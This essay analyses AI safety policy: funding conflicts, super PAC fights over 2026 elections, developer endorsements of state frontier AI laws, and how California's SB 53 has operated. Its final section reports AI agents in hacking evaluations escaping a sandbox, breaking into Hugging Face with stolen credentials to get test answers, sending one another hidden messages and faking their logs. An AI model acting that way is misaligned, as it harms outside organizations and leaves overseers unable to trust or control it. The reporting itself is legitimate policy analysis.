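Congress and federal agencies employ few people who understand AI, and outsiders have offered to supply more. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. These staff usually stay on their home employer's payroll, and the government may reimburse the cost.

Jason Matheny, now RAND's president and previously the founding director of CSET, used the act when he worked in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it every month, according to records that the Washington Examiner obtained. Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's work in government, although the donor had funded CSET.

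Horizon pays its fellows' salaries, so they cost their host offices less. In 2023 some worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping the majority leader prepare AI legislation, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on two congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET.

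Open Philanthropy's website said that fellows would help draft legislation, but the offices described smaller roles. Young's office said its fellow mostly worked on biotechnology, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said the fellow there had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. Young later co-introduced the 2024 bill on the US AI Safety Institute, but that doesn't show that a fellow wrote any of it. Although the offices had reason to play down the fellows' work, the placements are better evidence of access than of influence over a particular clause.

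### The stake in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

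Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, criticized these links. He said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest, and that the AI industry was in effect placing staff in Congress to write its own rules. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that Open Philanthropy's experts would push Congress toward licensing, which only a few large companies could afford.

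Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 slightly weakens that reply, because it said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said no particular worldview was expected.

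A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, Mike Levine, argued that rules for frontier models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic most and help smaller competitors. Later state laws support his argument, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their heavier duties only on large developers. Anthropic also didn't ask for everything the grantees recommended. Its co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", while Matheny was recommending it to Congress.

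Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He says his conviction about computing power predates Anthropic, so his work on chip export controls is a poor example of a funder's investment shaping policy.

Moskovitz said in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go to his philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer gains personally, but the charity still benefits if Anthropic does well, so critics can still object when its grantees advise governments on AI companies.

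Secrecy made the suspicion worse. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". RAND said he made the request because the proposal was unfinished.

### Letters and subpoenas

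In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies to object that fellows and borrowed staff might be shaping policy for their funders' benefit. His letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, noted that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. He asked for the names of everyone RAND had hired from the government since Biden signed the executive order, and of everyone at RAND who had been on another organization's payroll since January 2021. Cruz was in the minority party at the time, so he could not compel RAND to provide these records.

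In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI could demand documents because it was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop its restructuring. Encode had filed a brief opposing the restructuring. OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits that had criticized it.

Calvin made this public in October, saying that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages, including those with California legislators. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that it was reasonable to ask who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. Encode said that Musk did not fund it. Kwon's answer explains the questions about funding, but it is harder to see why a search for Musk's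 involvement needed Calvin's correspondence about a state bill. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed the month after they were served.

### Leading the Future and the Bores primary

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown and warn other politicians.

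Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Some of the money went to advertisements about his former job at Palantir. As of June, he was the only candidate the group had opposed.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, with about 35 percent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39. Lasher had always been the favorite, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. The retiring incumbent and Governor Hochul, for whom Lasher had worked, both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

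Pro-regulation committees spent more than $19 million for Bores, over twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him.

| Source of support for Bores | Amount | Traceable to Anthropic employees |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First's network | More than $13 million | About $3.25 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | $3.3 million | None |
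| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people from the AI safety movement | $2.5 million | $790,000 |
| Direct donations from AI companies' employees | More than $450,000 | $263,000 |

The last column uses Transformer's tracker of federal election filings and assumes that all the employees' donations to Public First reached Bores. That is nearly right, because Public First raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's employees therefore gave about $4.3 million, or a little over a fifth of the total. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million of it.

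Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on condition that the money not be used to influence any candidate's election. For weeks, news outlets assumed that the first donation was paying for campaign advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected this in April and suggested that the mistake had helped Public First Action by making it look like a match for Leading the Future.

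The donation can still support election spending indirectly. A nonprofit like Public First Action may spend on elections if this is not its primary activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections without breaking that limit.

Most of those other donors are not publicly known. By April 2026, Public First Action had given super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it did not have to name, some of whom may also work at Anthropic. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* called this ironic for a group that campaigns for transparency, and noted that Leading the Future disclosed all its donors. However, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays an Intercept report that Leading the Future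 later routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

### Whether the attacks helped or hurt

Leading the Future's campaign probably helped the cause of regulation more than it hurt it. Bores's odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi were 10 percent when the group entered the race and 31 percent the day before the vote. His own campaigning may explain some of that rise, and Lasher's odds rose too. But the attack made a local primary national news, and Lasher, in his victory speech, told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

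The attack also brought donors to Public First Action, which said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June. Its organizers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. They had an interest in saying so, but Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 to its super PAC, had said months earlier that Leading the Future in particular had motivated him. Leading the Future also lost support. After the primary, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI's employees, and the investor Ron Conway said in October that he would not give again.

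NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won in November, against 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

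Public First backed winning candidates including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. The group also spent nearly $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy of Utah, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, months before she helped publish the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Public First picks people who already agree with it, so the money may have helped keep an ally in office without changing her views.

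Public opinion also moved for reasons unrelated to either network. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, after a year of protests over data centers and a series of AI-enabled hacks. But AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Few voters probably chose a candidate because of a super PAC's position on AI.

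Public scrutiny seems to have hurt the think tanks more than the campaign groups. RAND and CSET are useful to officials partly because both parties can trust their analysis, and Cruz's letters gave Republicans a reason to treat that analysis as partisan. Encode and Public First openly take sides, so attacks by OpenAI or its investors confirmed what the two groups had been telling their supporters.

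Leading the Future has said it will spend in the 2028 campaign, and it still had $34 million shortly before the election. It spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. But the Senate's 60-vote rule, which its spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed to after the election, still helps it.

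## Whether the wins depended on frontier developers' endorsement

OpenAI and Anthropic have often taken the same side on legislation, although OpenAI's president and Anthropic's employees paid for opposing campaigns in the 2026 elections. Both companies supported the frontier AI laws that New York and Illinois adopted, and Anthropic endorsed California's before it passed. Each of the three laws therefore had a leading developer's support when the governor signed it. Outside organizations may have won only what at least one developer was willing to accept, in which case they had less influence than a list of laws suggests.

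An endorsement here means a developer's public support for a specific text, so neither silence nor general praise for AI safety counts.

### Four claims about endorsement

People who argue over these laws tend to mix up four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

- The endorsement was necessary, so the measure would have failed without it. A frontier law that passed while the leading developers opposed it would disprove this.
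- The endorsement was sufficient, so the measure went through once a leading developer backed it. An endorsed measure that failed would disprove this.
- Legislators bought the endorsement with weaker text. The evidence would be cuts that came shortly before the endorsement and matched that developer's requests.
- The developer endorsed something that was going to pass anyway. Its support would then come late, when informed observers already expected the measure to succeed.

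Several of these can be true of one law. For example, if a governor won't sign a bill without a developer's support, the developer can demand cuts to the bill, so the endorsement can be both necessary and obtained through concessions.

### Where each developer stood

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other developers and trade groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Accepted the White House's voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Same; praised the order in August 2024 | Google, Meta and Microsoft accepted the commitments | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
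| UK AI Safety Institute | Agreed in May 2023 to work with the taskforce that became the institute | Same | Google DeepMind did the same | Founded November 2023 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Agreed to testing, August 2024; asked Congress for a law, October 2024 | Same | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing, May 2026 | Still operating under a new name; no law |
| SB 1047 (California) | Cautious support, August 2024 | Opposed, August 21, 2024 | Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed; Elon Musk of xAI in favor | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
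| Federal moratorium on state AI laws | Its chief executive argued against it, June 2025 | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws, March 2025 | Google and Meta warned against state AI laws in general | Struck out July 1, 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Committed to sign by July 30, 2025 | Same | Google and Microsoft signed; xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused | Published July 10, 2025 |
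| SB 53 (California) | Endorsed September 8, 2025 | Asked for another way to comply, August 11; praised the law after the signing | Meta praised the law after the signing; trade groups opposed it | Signed September 29, 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York), June 2025 text | No endorsement on record | Lobbied for SB 53's text instead | Trade groups opposed | Passed; the governor demanded a replacement |
| RAISE Act, rewritten | Supported, December 2025 | Same | Tech:NYC welcomed it | Signed December 19, 2025 |
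| SB 315 (Illinois) | Supported; says it was the first developer to do so | Endorsed by late May 2026 | Two trade groups objected | Signed July 6, 2026 |
| SB 5 (Connecticut) | No position on record | No position on record | A trade group asked for a veto, May 7, 2026 | Signed in May 2026 |

Developers most readily supported measures that left them in control of their models. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, arguing that federal agencies should handle the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also praised Biden's executive order and mentioned that it had endorsed the Senate bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a legal basis. The order required reports and the institute relied on voluntary testing, whereas SB 1047 could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

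Other companies disagreed about SB 1047. The Decoder described Anthropic as cautiously supporting the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED a year later that the company had "mixed feelings" because it feared the tests the bill prescribed would soon be out of date. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters as part of a vocal campaign against the bill. Elon Musk backed it, and Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that his company's head of legal signed a letter of support along with current and former employees of other developers.

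### Support that was not enough

The Senate bill that OpenAI endorsed in 2024 is the clearest evidence that endorsement is not enough. Anthropic also wanted Congress to pass such a law, but neither chamber voted on one.

Musk's support for SB 1047 points the same way, though less clearly. He controlled a frontier developer, but he spoke as an individual and had other disputes with OpenAI, so Newsom may have discounted his opinion. Anthropic's position was too hedged to count as an endorsement. No governor has vetoed a frontier bill that a leading developer had endorsed without reservations, so whether one company's full support is enough remains untested in the states.

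### Counterexamples to necessity

The defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws did not depend on the industry's help. OpenAI and others wanted federal rules in place of state ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times in June 2025, but the deciding figure was Marsha Blackburn, who was concerned about child safety and musicians. Anthropic's opposition probably helped campaigners show that not every AI company shared the industry's view, but there is little sign that it changed any votes.

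Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, is limited evidence that a bill can become law without frontier developers' endorsement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed it at a hearing on March 4, 2026, and asked for a veto on May 7, but Governor Ned Lamont signed it. However, SB 5 covers many subjects besides frontier models, and a trade group's objection doesn't establish what OpenAI or Anthropic thought.

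Legislatures have passed frontier AI bills without the developers' endorsement. California's SB 1047 passed both houses despite opposition from four of the largest AI companies, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In New York, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied legislators against the RAISE Act without success, then turned to the governor. Hochul demanded a replacement for the bill.

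If developers' acceptance was necessary anywhere, it was therefore in getting the governor's signature. That is plausible because a governor answers for the whole state's economy, and one person is easier to lobby than two chambers. Newsom opened his veto message with the number of AI companies in California. But he may not have needed the companies to endorse a bill, only to refrain from threatening to leave.

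The EU code of practice depended more directly on developers, since a voluntary code has no effect if nobody signs it. Meta's refusal to sign showed that the code did not need every developer.

### The cuts to SB 53 came before the endorsement

Wiener wrote to several AI companies in July 2025, soon after the governor's experts reported, asking for suggestions on SB 53, according to a Politico report cited in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The article adds that Wiener's spokesman said Anthropic provided "technical assistance" and that Wiener also held talks with TechNet, a technology trade group.

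By early September, legislators had dropped the independent audits and raised the revenue threshold. Between September 2 and 5 they narrowed the whistleblower protection. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the last amendment and four days before the Assembly's final vote. Legislators made no further cuts, so any concessions developers won for their support or silence came before the endorsement.

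The order of events fits the claim that legislators weakened the bill to win Anthropic's endorsement, but the details fit Anthropic's interests less well than its competitors'. The new revenue threshold was five times the one Anthropic had proposed in July. The higher threshold did not benefit Anthropic, which Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* lists among the companies still covered. Amodei told KQED that SB 53 could have gone further. That is weak evidence, since he might say the same of any bill he supported, but no public document shows that Anthropic asked for the September cuts.

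OpenAI's influence is easier to trace. On August 11, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept federal laws, regulations or guidance as equivalent if they are at least as strict, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). It does not list the EU code as an equivalent. OpenAI therefore got something close to the federal half of its request, on stricter terms. After the signing, its spokesperson praised the law for creating "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*. A legislator who expected a federal law might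 have written the clause without OpenAI's prompting, but Dayen also reports that OpenAI and other large technology companies helped weaken the bill.

California's trade groups asked for many of the changes and still opposed the bill. Their joint letter refers to the text "as amended September 5th", so they had read the final version. If Wiener made the cuts to win their support, he failed, but he may have made them to keep the largest companies from publicly opposing the bill. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53, according to Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, though Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) reports that both had warned against state AI legislation in general.

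Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team about the whistleblower section. He defended the compromise, saying Encode took the developers' worries about trade secrets seriously. Other supporters of the early draft, including Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, regretted the result.

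The public may never learn which company asked for which change. Wiener said he could not recall the details, his office declined to name the people involved, and the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no correspondence with Wiener or his staff.

### How likely SB 53 was before Anthropic backed it

In early September, before Anthropic's endorsement, Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had just left the White House, told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month. If he was right, the endorsement could have raised the bill's chances by at most 25 percentage points. But this was one person's estimate, and it may already have included some of the endorsement's effect if he expected Anthropic to support the bill.

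Anthropic's endorsement could still have mattered, despite Ball's confidence. Newsom had vetoed the last bill, and Ron Conway, an influential Democratic donor, was among the people who might have persuaded him to veto another. Even if Newsom was three-quarters persuaded, he could have changed his mind. KQED thought Anthropic's support might help convince him.

OpenAI's and Meta's praise did not help SB 53 pass, since it came after Newsom had signed the bill. Meta called the law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Companies often welcome a law once it applies to them, so such statements are weak evidence of whether they would have accepted it earlier.

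In New York, developers publicly supported the bill after Governor Hochul rewrote it. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed act because two large states would now have similar rules, though OpenAI still preferred a national standard. The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future had lobbied Hochul to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53. Alex Bores, who wrote the original bill, blamed pressure from large technology companies for Hochul's changes, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*.

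Concessions better explain developers' support in New York than in California, but the governor made them, and the bill's sponsors then won back some of what she had conceded. Developers also had little reason to withhold support, because they already had to meet most of the same requirements in California.

### Illinois kept its audits

Illinois's SB 315 is the best evidence that winning a developer's support does not always require a weaker bill. It resembles the California and New York laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California's legislators removed such a requirement from SB 53 before Anthropic endorsed the bill, and New York's removed one from the RAISE Act before passing it.

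Trade groups opposed the audits in the Illinois bill. TechNet told a committee on May 20, 2026, that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). A week later, on the morning of the House vote, Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, sent legislators a letter against the bill. The House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker said the same day that he would sign it. Only five senators voted against it. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill with the audits in it.

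OpenAI's position changed considerably within a few months. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, it had earlier backed a different Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Lehane later said that the company had never supported the shield and that its blanket support for the bill had been an oversight. In April 2026, another OpenAI representative told a state Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could together set a "de facto national direction of travel". By May, Lehane was describing the passage of similar laws in several states as the company's strategy.

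This was close to a reversal for OpenAI. In September 2025 the policy researcher Miles Brundage suspected that the company mainly wanted to "make the number of bills go down". Congress refused to override state laws in July 2025 and again in December, and a company that expects state laws to survive has good reason to make them alike. The change therefore supports the claim that developers endorse what is going to pass anyway, though more for state regulation as a whole than for any one bill. SB 315 was not yet certain to pass when OpenAI testified in April.

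The audits are also easier for developers to accept than they sound. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that they check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that an auditor could confirm that a company had taken every step it promised even if the model was still too risky to release. He expects the large accounting firms to do some of the audits, along with smaller research organizations such as METR. The law does not take effect until January 2028, so developers have time to build the market for auditors or to persuade Congress to replace the law.

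OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly backed two California bills, SB 813, on independent bodies that would assess AI models, and AB 1405, on the people who audit AI systems, so their acceptance of auditors was not limited to Illinois. SB 315 was still a gain for the advocates, because they had lost the same provision in California and New York a year earlier.

### United and divided business

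Political scientists have found that a united business community has less influence than it appears to. Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify the issues on which American companies had agreed since the 1950s. These tended to be prominent and partisan, and legislators paid close attention to voters on them. Companies usually do better on narrow issues that the public doesn't follow. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall's findings on the European Union fit this pattern.

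SB 53 raised both public and legal questions. The public question was whether California should have a frontier AI law at all, and polls favored regulation. The legal questions included who counts as a whistleblower and whether a company must report stolen weights only if the theft has caused an injury. The companies lost on whether to have a law but won on many of its details. This would probably have happened even if Anthropic had not endorsed the bill.

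A single developer that disagrees with the rest of the industry can still be useful. When every company says that a rule is impossible to follow, officials have trouble judging the claim. Anthropic told the California committee that SB 53 would formalize what it and several competitors were already doing, which made the claim hard to sustain. Amodei made the same point to KQED, saying that Anthropic tested its models carefully while remaining profitable and growing fast. Advocates can make this argument too, but a company that will have to pay for compliance is more credible about its cost.

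But one dissenter in the industry wasn't enough to save SB 1047. The industry was already divided in 2024, when Musk supported the bill, Anthropic partly supported it, and the rest opposed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed it. R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill* recounts that a coalition including Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group wrote to Newsom that the bill was "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted".

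Between the two Californian bills, Anthropic moved from cautious support to full support. OpenAI and Meta moved from open opposition to public silence, a larger change that probably mattered more to Newsom. SB 53 contained no ban on releasing a model and no mandatory shutdown, which explains their silence more simply than Anthropic's example does. The removal of those provisions is therefore the first explanation to consider for Newsom's support.

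In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while trade groups representing a wider range of technology companies opposed it. The two developers already had to comply with similar laws elsewhere, which may help explain their support, while the trade groups' other members may have feared a precedent for regulating them. A legislator voting for the bill could therefore say truthfully that the companies it would affect most supported it.

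### Regulatory capture or reassurance

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends rules to its own benefit. During the debate over SB 1047, Fortune (2024) described the fear that regulation would favor a few developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, over their competitors and the public. On this view, a developer's endorsement of a law is a reason for suspicion. Anthropic's own letter offers some support for that suspicion. Anthropic argued in it that a level playing field would remove the incentive to cut back on safety, and a company that already publishes its safety tests gains when competitors must do the same.

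This criticism is weaker when it concerns small competitors. The heavier duties in all three state laws begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't keep start-ups out. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it. California's trade groups complained that the threshold exempted small developers of powerful models.

A stronger criticism is that developers accept a light rule so that they can cite it against a heavier one. The main example is New York, where industry lobbyists asked the state to adopt the text of SB 53, which they had opposed in California. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if SB 53 turned out to be the only AI safety law California ever signed, it was "nowhere near good enough". Developers' support makes that outcome more likely, since legislators who have passed a law that everyone supported may feel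 they have finished.

Advocates who welcome endorsements reply that a modest law is better than another veto. A hesitant governor can point to a company's support if critics accuse him of driving business away. Wiener used Anthropic's support this way, calling it "a homegrown San Francisco company" that had proved a company could be both responsible and successful. Sneha Revanur of Encode likewise presented SB 53 as proof that safety need not stifle progress.

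Events since 2025 partly support both sides. SB 53 limited New York's law, as the critics feared, but Illinois then added audits to the same template with developers' support. The developers' wish for uniform rules may even help advocates. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three states' laws as essentially a national framework. If a fourth state copied the framework and added one new duty, developers might prefer that to a bill written from scratch because it would require little more of them. Advocates could use this approach to strengthen the rules gradually, but it would be a poor way to win a ban on dangerous releases, because developers have consistently resisted such bans.

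### What four bills can show

Four frontier safety bills have reached a governor in California, New York and Illinois. If the rewritten RAISE Act counts as the New York bill, three had a developer's endorsement by the time the governor signed, and the fourth, SB 1047, had no full endorsement and met a veto. This looks like strong evidence that endorsement matters. But suppose it had no effect, and that one bill in four was bound to fail for other reasons. The chance that the failure would happen to be the one unendorsed bill is

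1 ÷ 4 = 25 percent.

The June text of the RAISE Act arguably better describes what reached Hochul. Using that text, governors accepted two endorsed bills and refused two unendorsed ones. There are six ways to choose two bills out of four, so the same calculation gives 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 percent. Both figures are too high to rule out coincidence, and they make the evidence look stronger than it is because they treat the four decisions as independent, even though Hochul and the Illinois legislators had SB 53 to copy.

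More cases alone would not show whether endorsement mattered, because the milder bills are the ones that developers endorse and governors sign. SB 1047 lacked an endorsement and also had the strictest requirements. Illinois helps a little to separate endorsement from mildness, since it added a duty and kept the endorsements, but the duty was small by the standards of 2024. It would be more informative if a governor signed a strict bill over the united opposition of the leading developers, or vetoed a mild one that they had endorsed, but neither has happened.

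## What the rules have changed since they took effect

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's law starts in January 2027 and Illinois's a year later, so SB 53 is the only state frontier law with a record to examine. Its first real test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other organizations' computers during safety evaluations.

### Frameworks that developers already had

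The largest developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so a framework on OpenAI's or Anthropic's website in 2026 is poor evidence that the law changed anything. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and helped shape the bill, told a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local).

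In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI seemed to have released it without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI had violated its own framework, and such violations had been illegal since January.

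OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said, as it had in the safety report published with the model, that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (roughly, the ability to work for a long time without supervision). OpenAI had therefore settled the meaning of its own unclear rule on the day the rule first mattered. The duty to describe safeguards "in specific detail", which legislators had cut from SB 53, might have prevented the dispute.

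The complaint is still the best example of outsiders using SB 53's main idea, since the Midas Project only had to compare two public documents. But OpenAI was already publishing both kinds of document before 2026. The law made an inconsistency between them a possible violation rather than just an embarrassment.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

A developer can also rewrite a promise it finds inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

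SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic's change to its policy, because the law lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons. Critics could discuss the change because it was public, but they could have done so under the voluntary system too, since Anthropic had published earlier versions of the policy.

SB 53 didn't prevent AI developers from retreating from their promises to pause, and it probably didn't cause the retreat either. Anthropic's new policy came less than two months after the law made such promises enforceable, but Semafor attributed the change to Anthropic not wanting to slow down, a motive the company would have had anyway. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

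### The Hugging Face breach and the duty to report

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox with no direct route to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside, escaped, and reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. The California State Assembly's briefing for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

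Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known financial loss was small.

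The fourth kind is deception, and Arnold and Llerena divided it into three conditions:

1. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. They thought this arguable, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack inside a closed environment, not whether they would attack a real company, so they thought the incident arguably met this condition.
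3. The behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". They considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, since a theft of test answers is a long way from mass injury.

The evidence on the first condition has since become stronger. On August 26, METR, which had investigated with OpenAI's permission, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had testified 16 days earlier, and his office could have reconsidered, but in September its spokesperson still said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The third condition would have remained a problem even then, because officials need the details of an incident to judge whether it shows a greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer only has to send them a report if it does.

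The state might not have learned much from a report. Arnold and Llerena point out that existing laws require little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on July 21, eight days after the hacking ended, and its blog post gave more detail than those laws require. SB 53 would have allowed it 15 days to report.

### How outsiders learned about the incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found three cases of its models getting into outside organizations' systems. Other incidents became public later in other ways.

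| Incident | Was a report due under SB 53? | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | No, according to the state | Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it; OpenAI then admitted its role |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems through a badly configured test environment | No, according to Mission Local | Anthropic reviewed its past tests |
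| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website, May | No, according to Mission Local | Reuters reported it in September |
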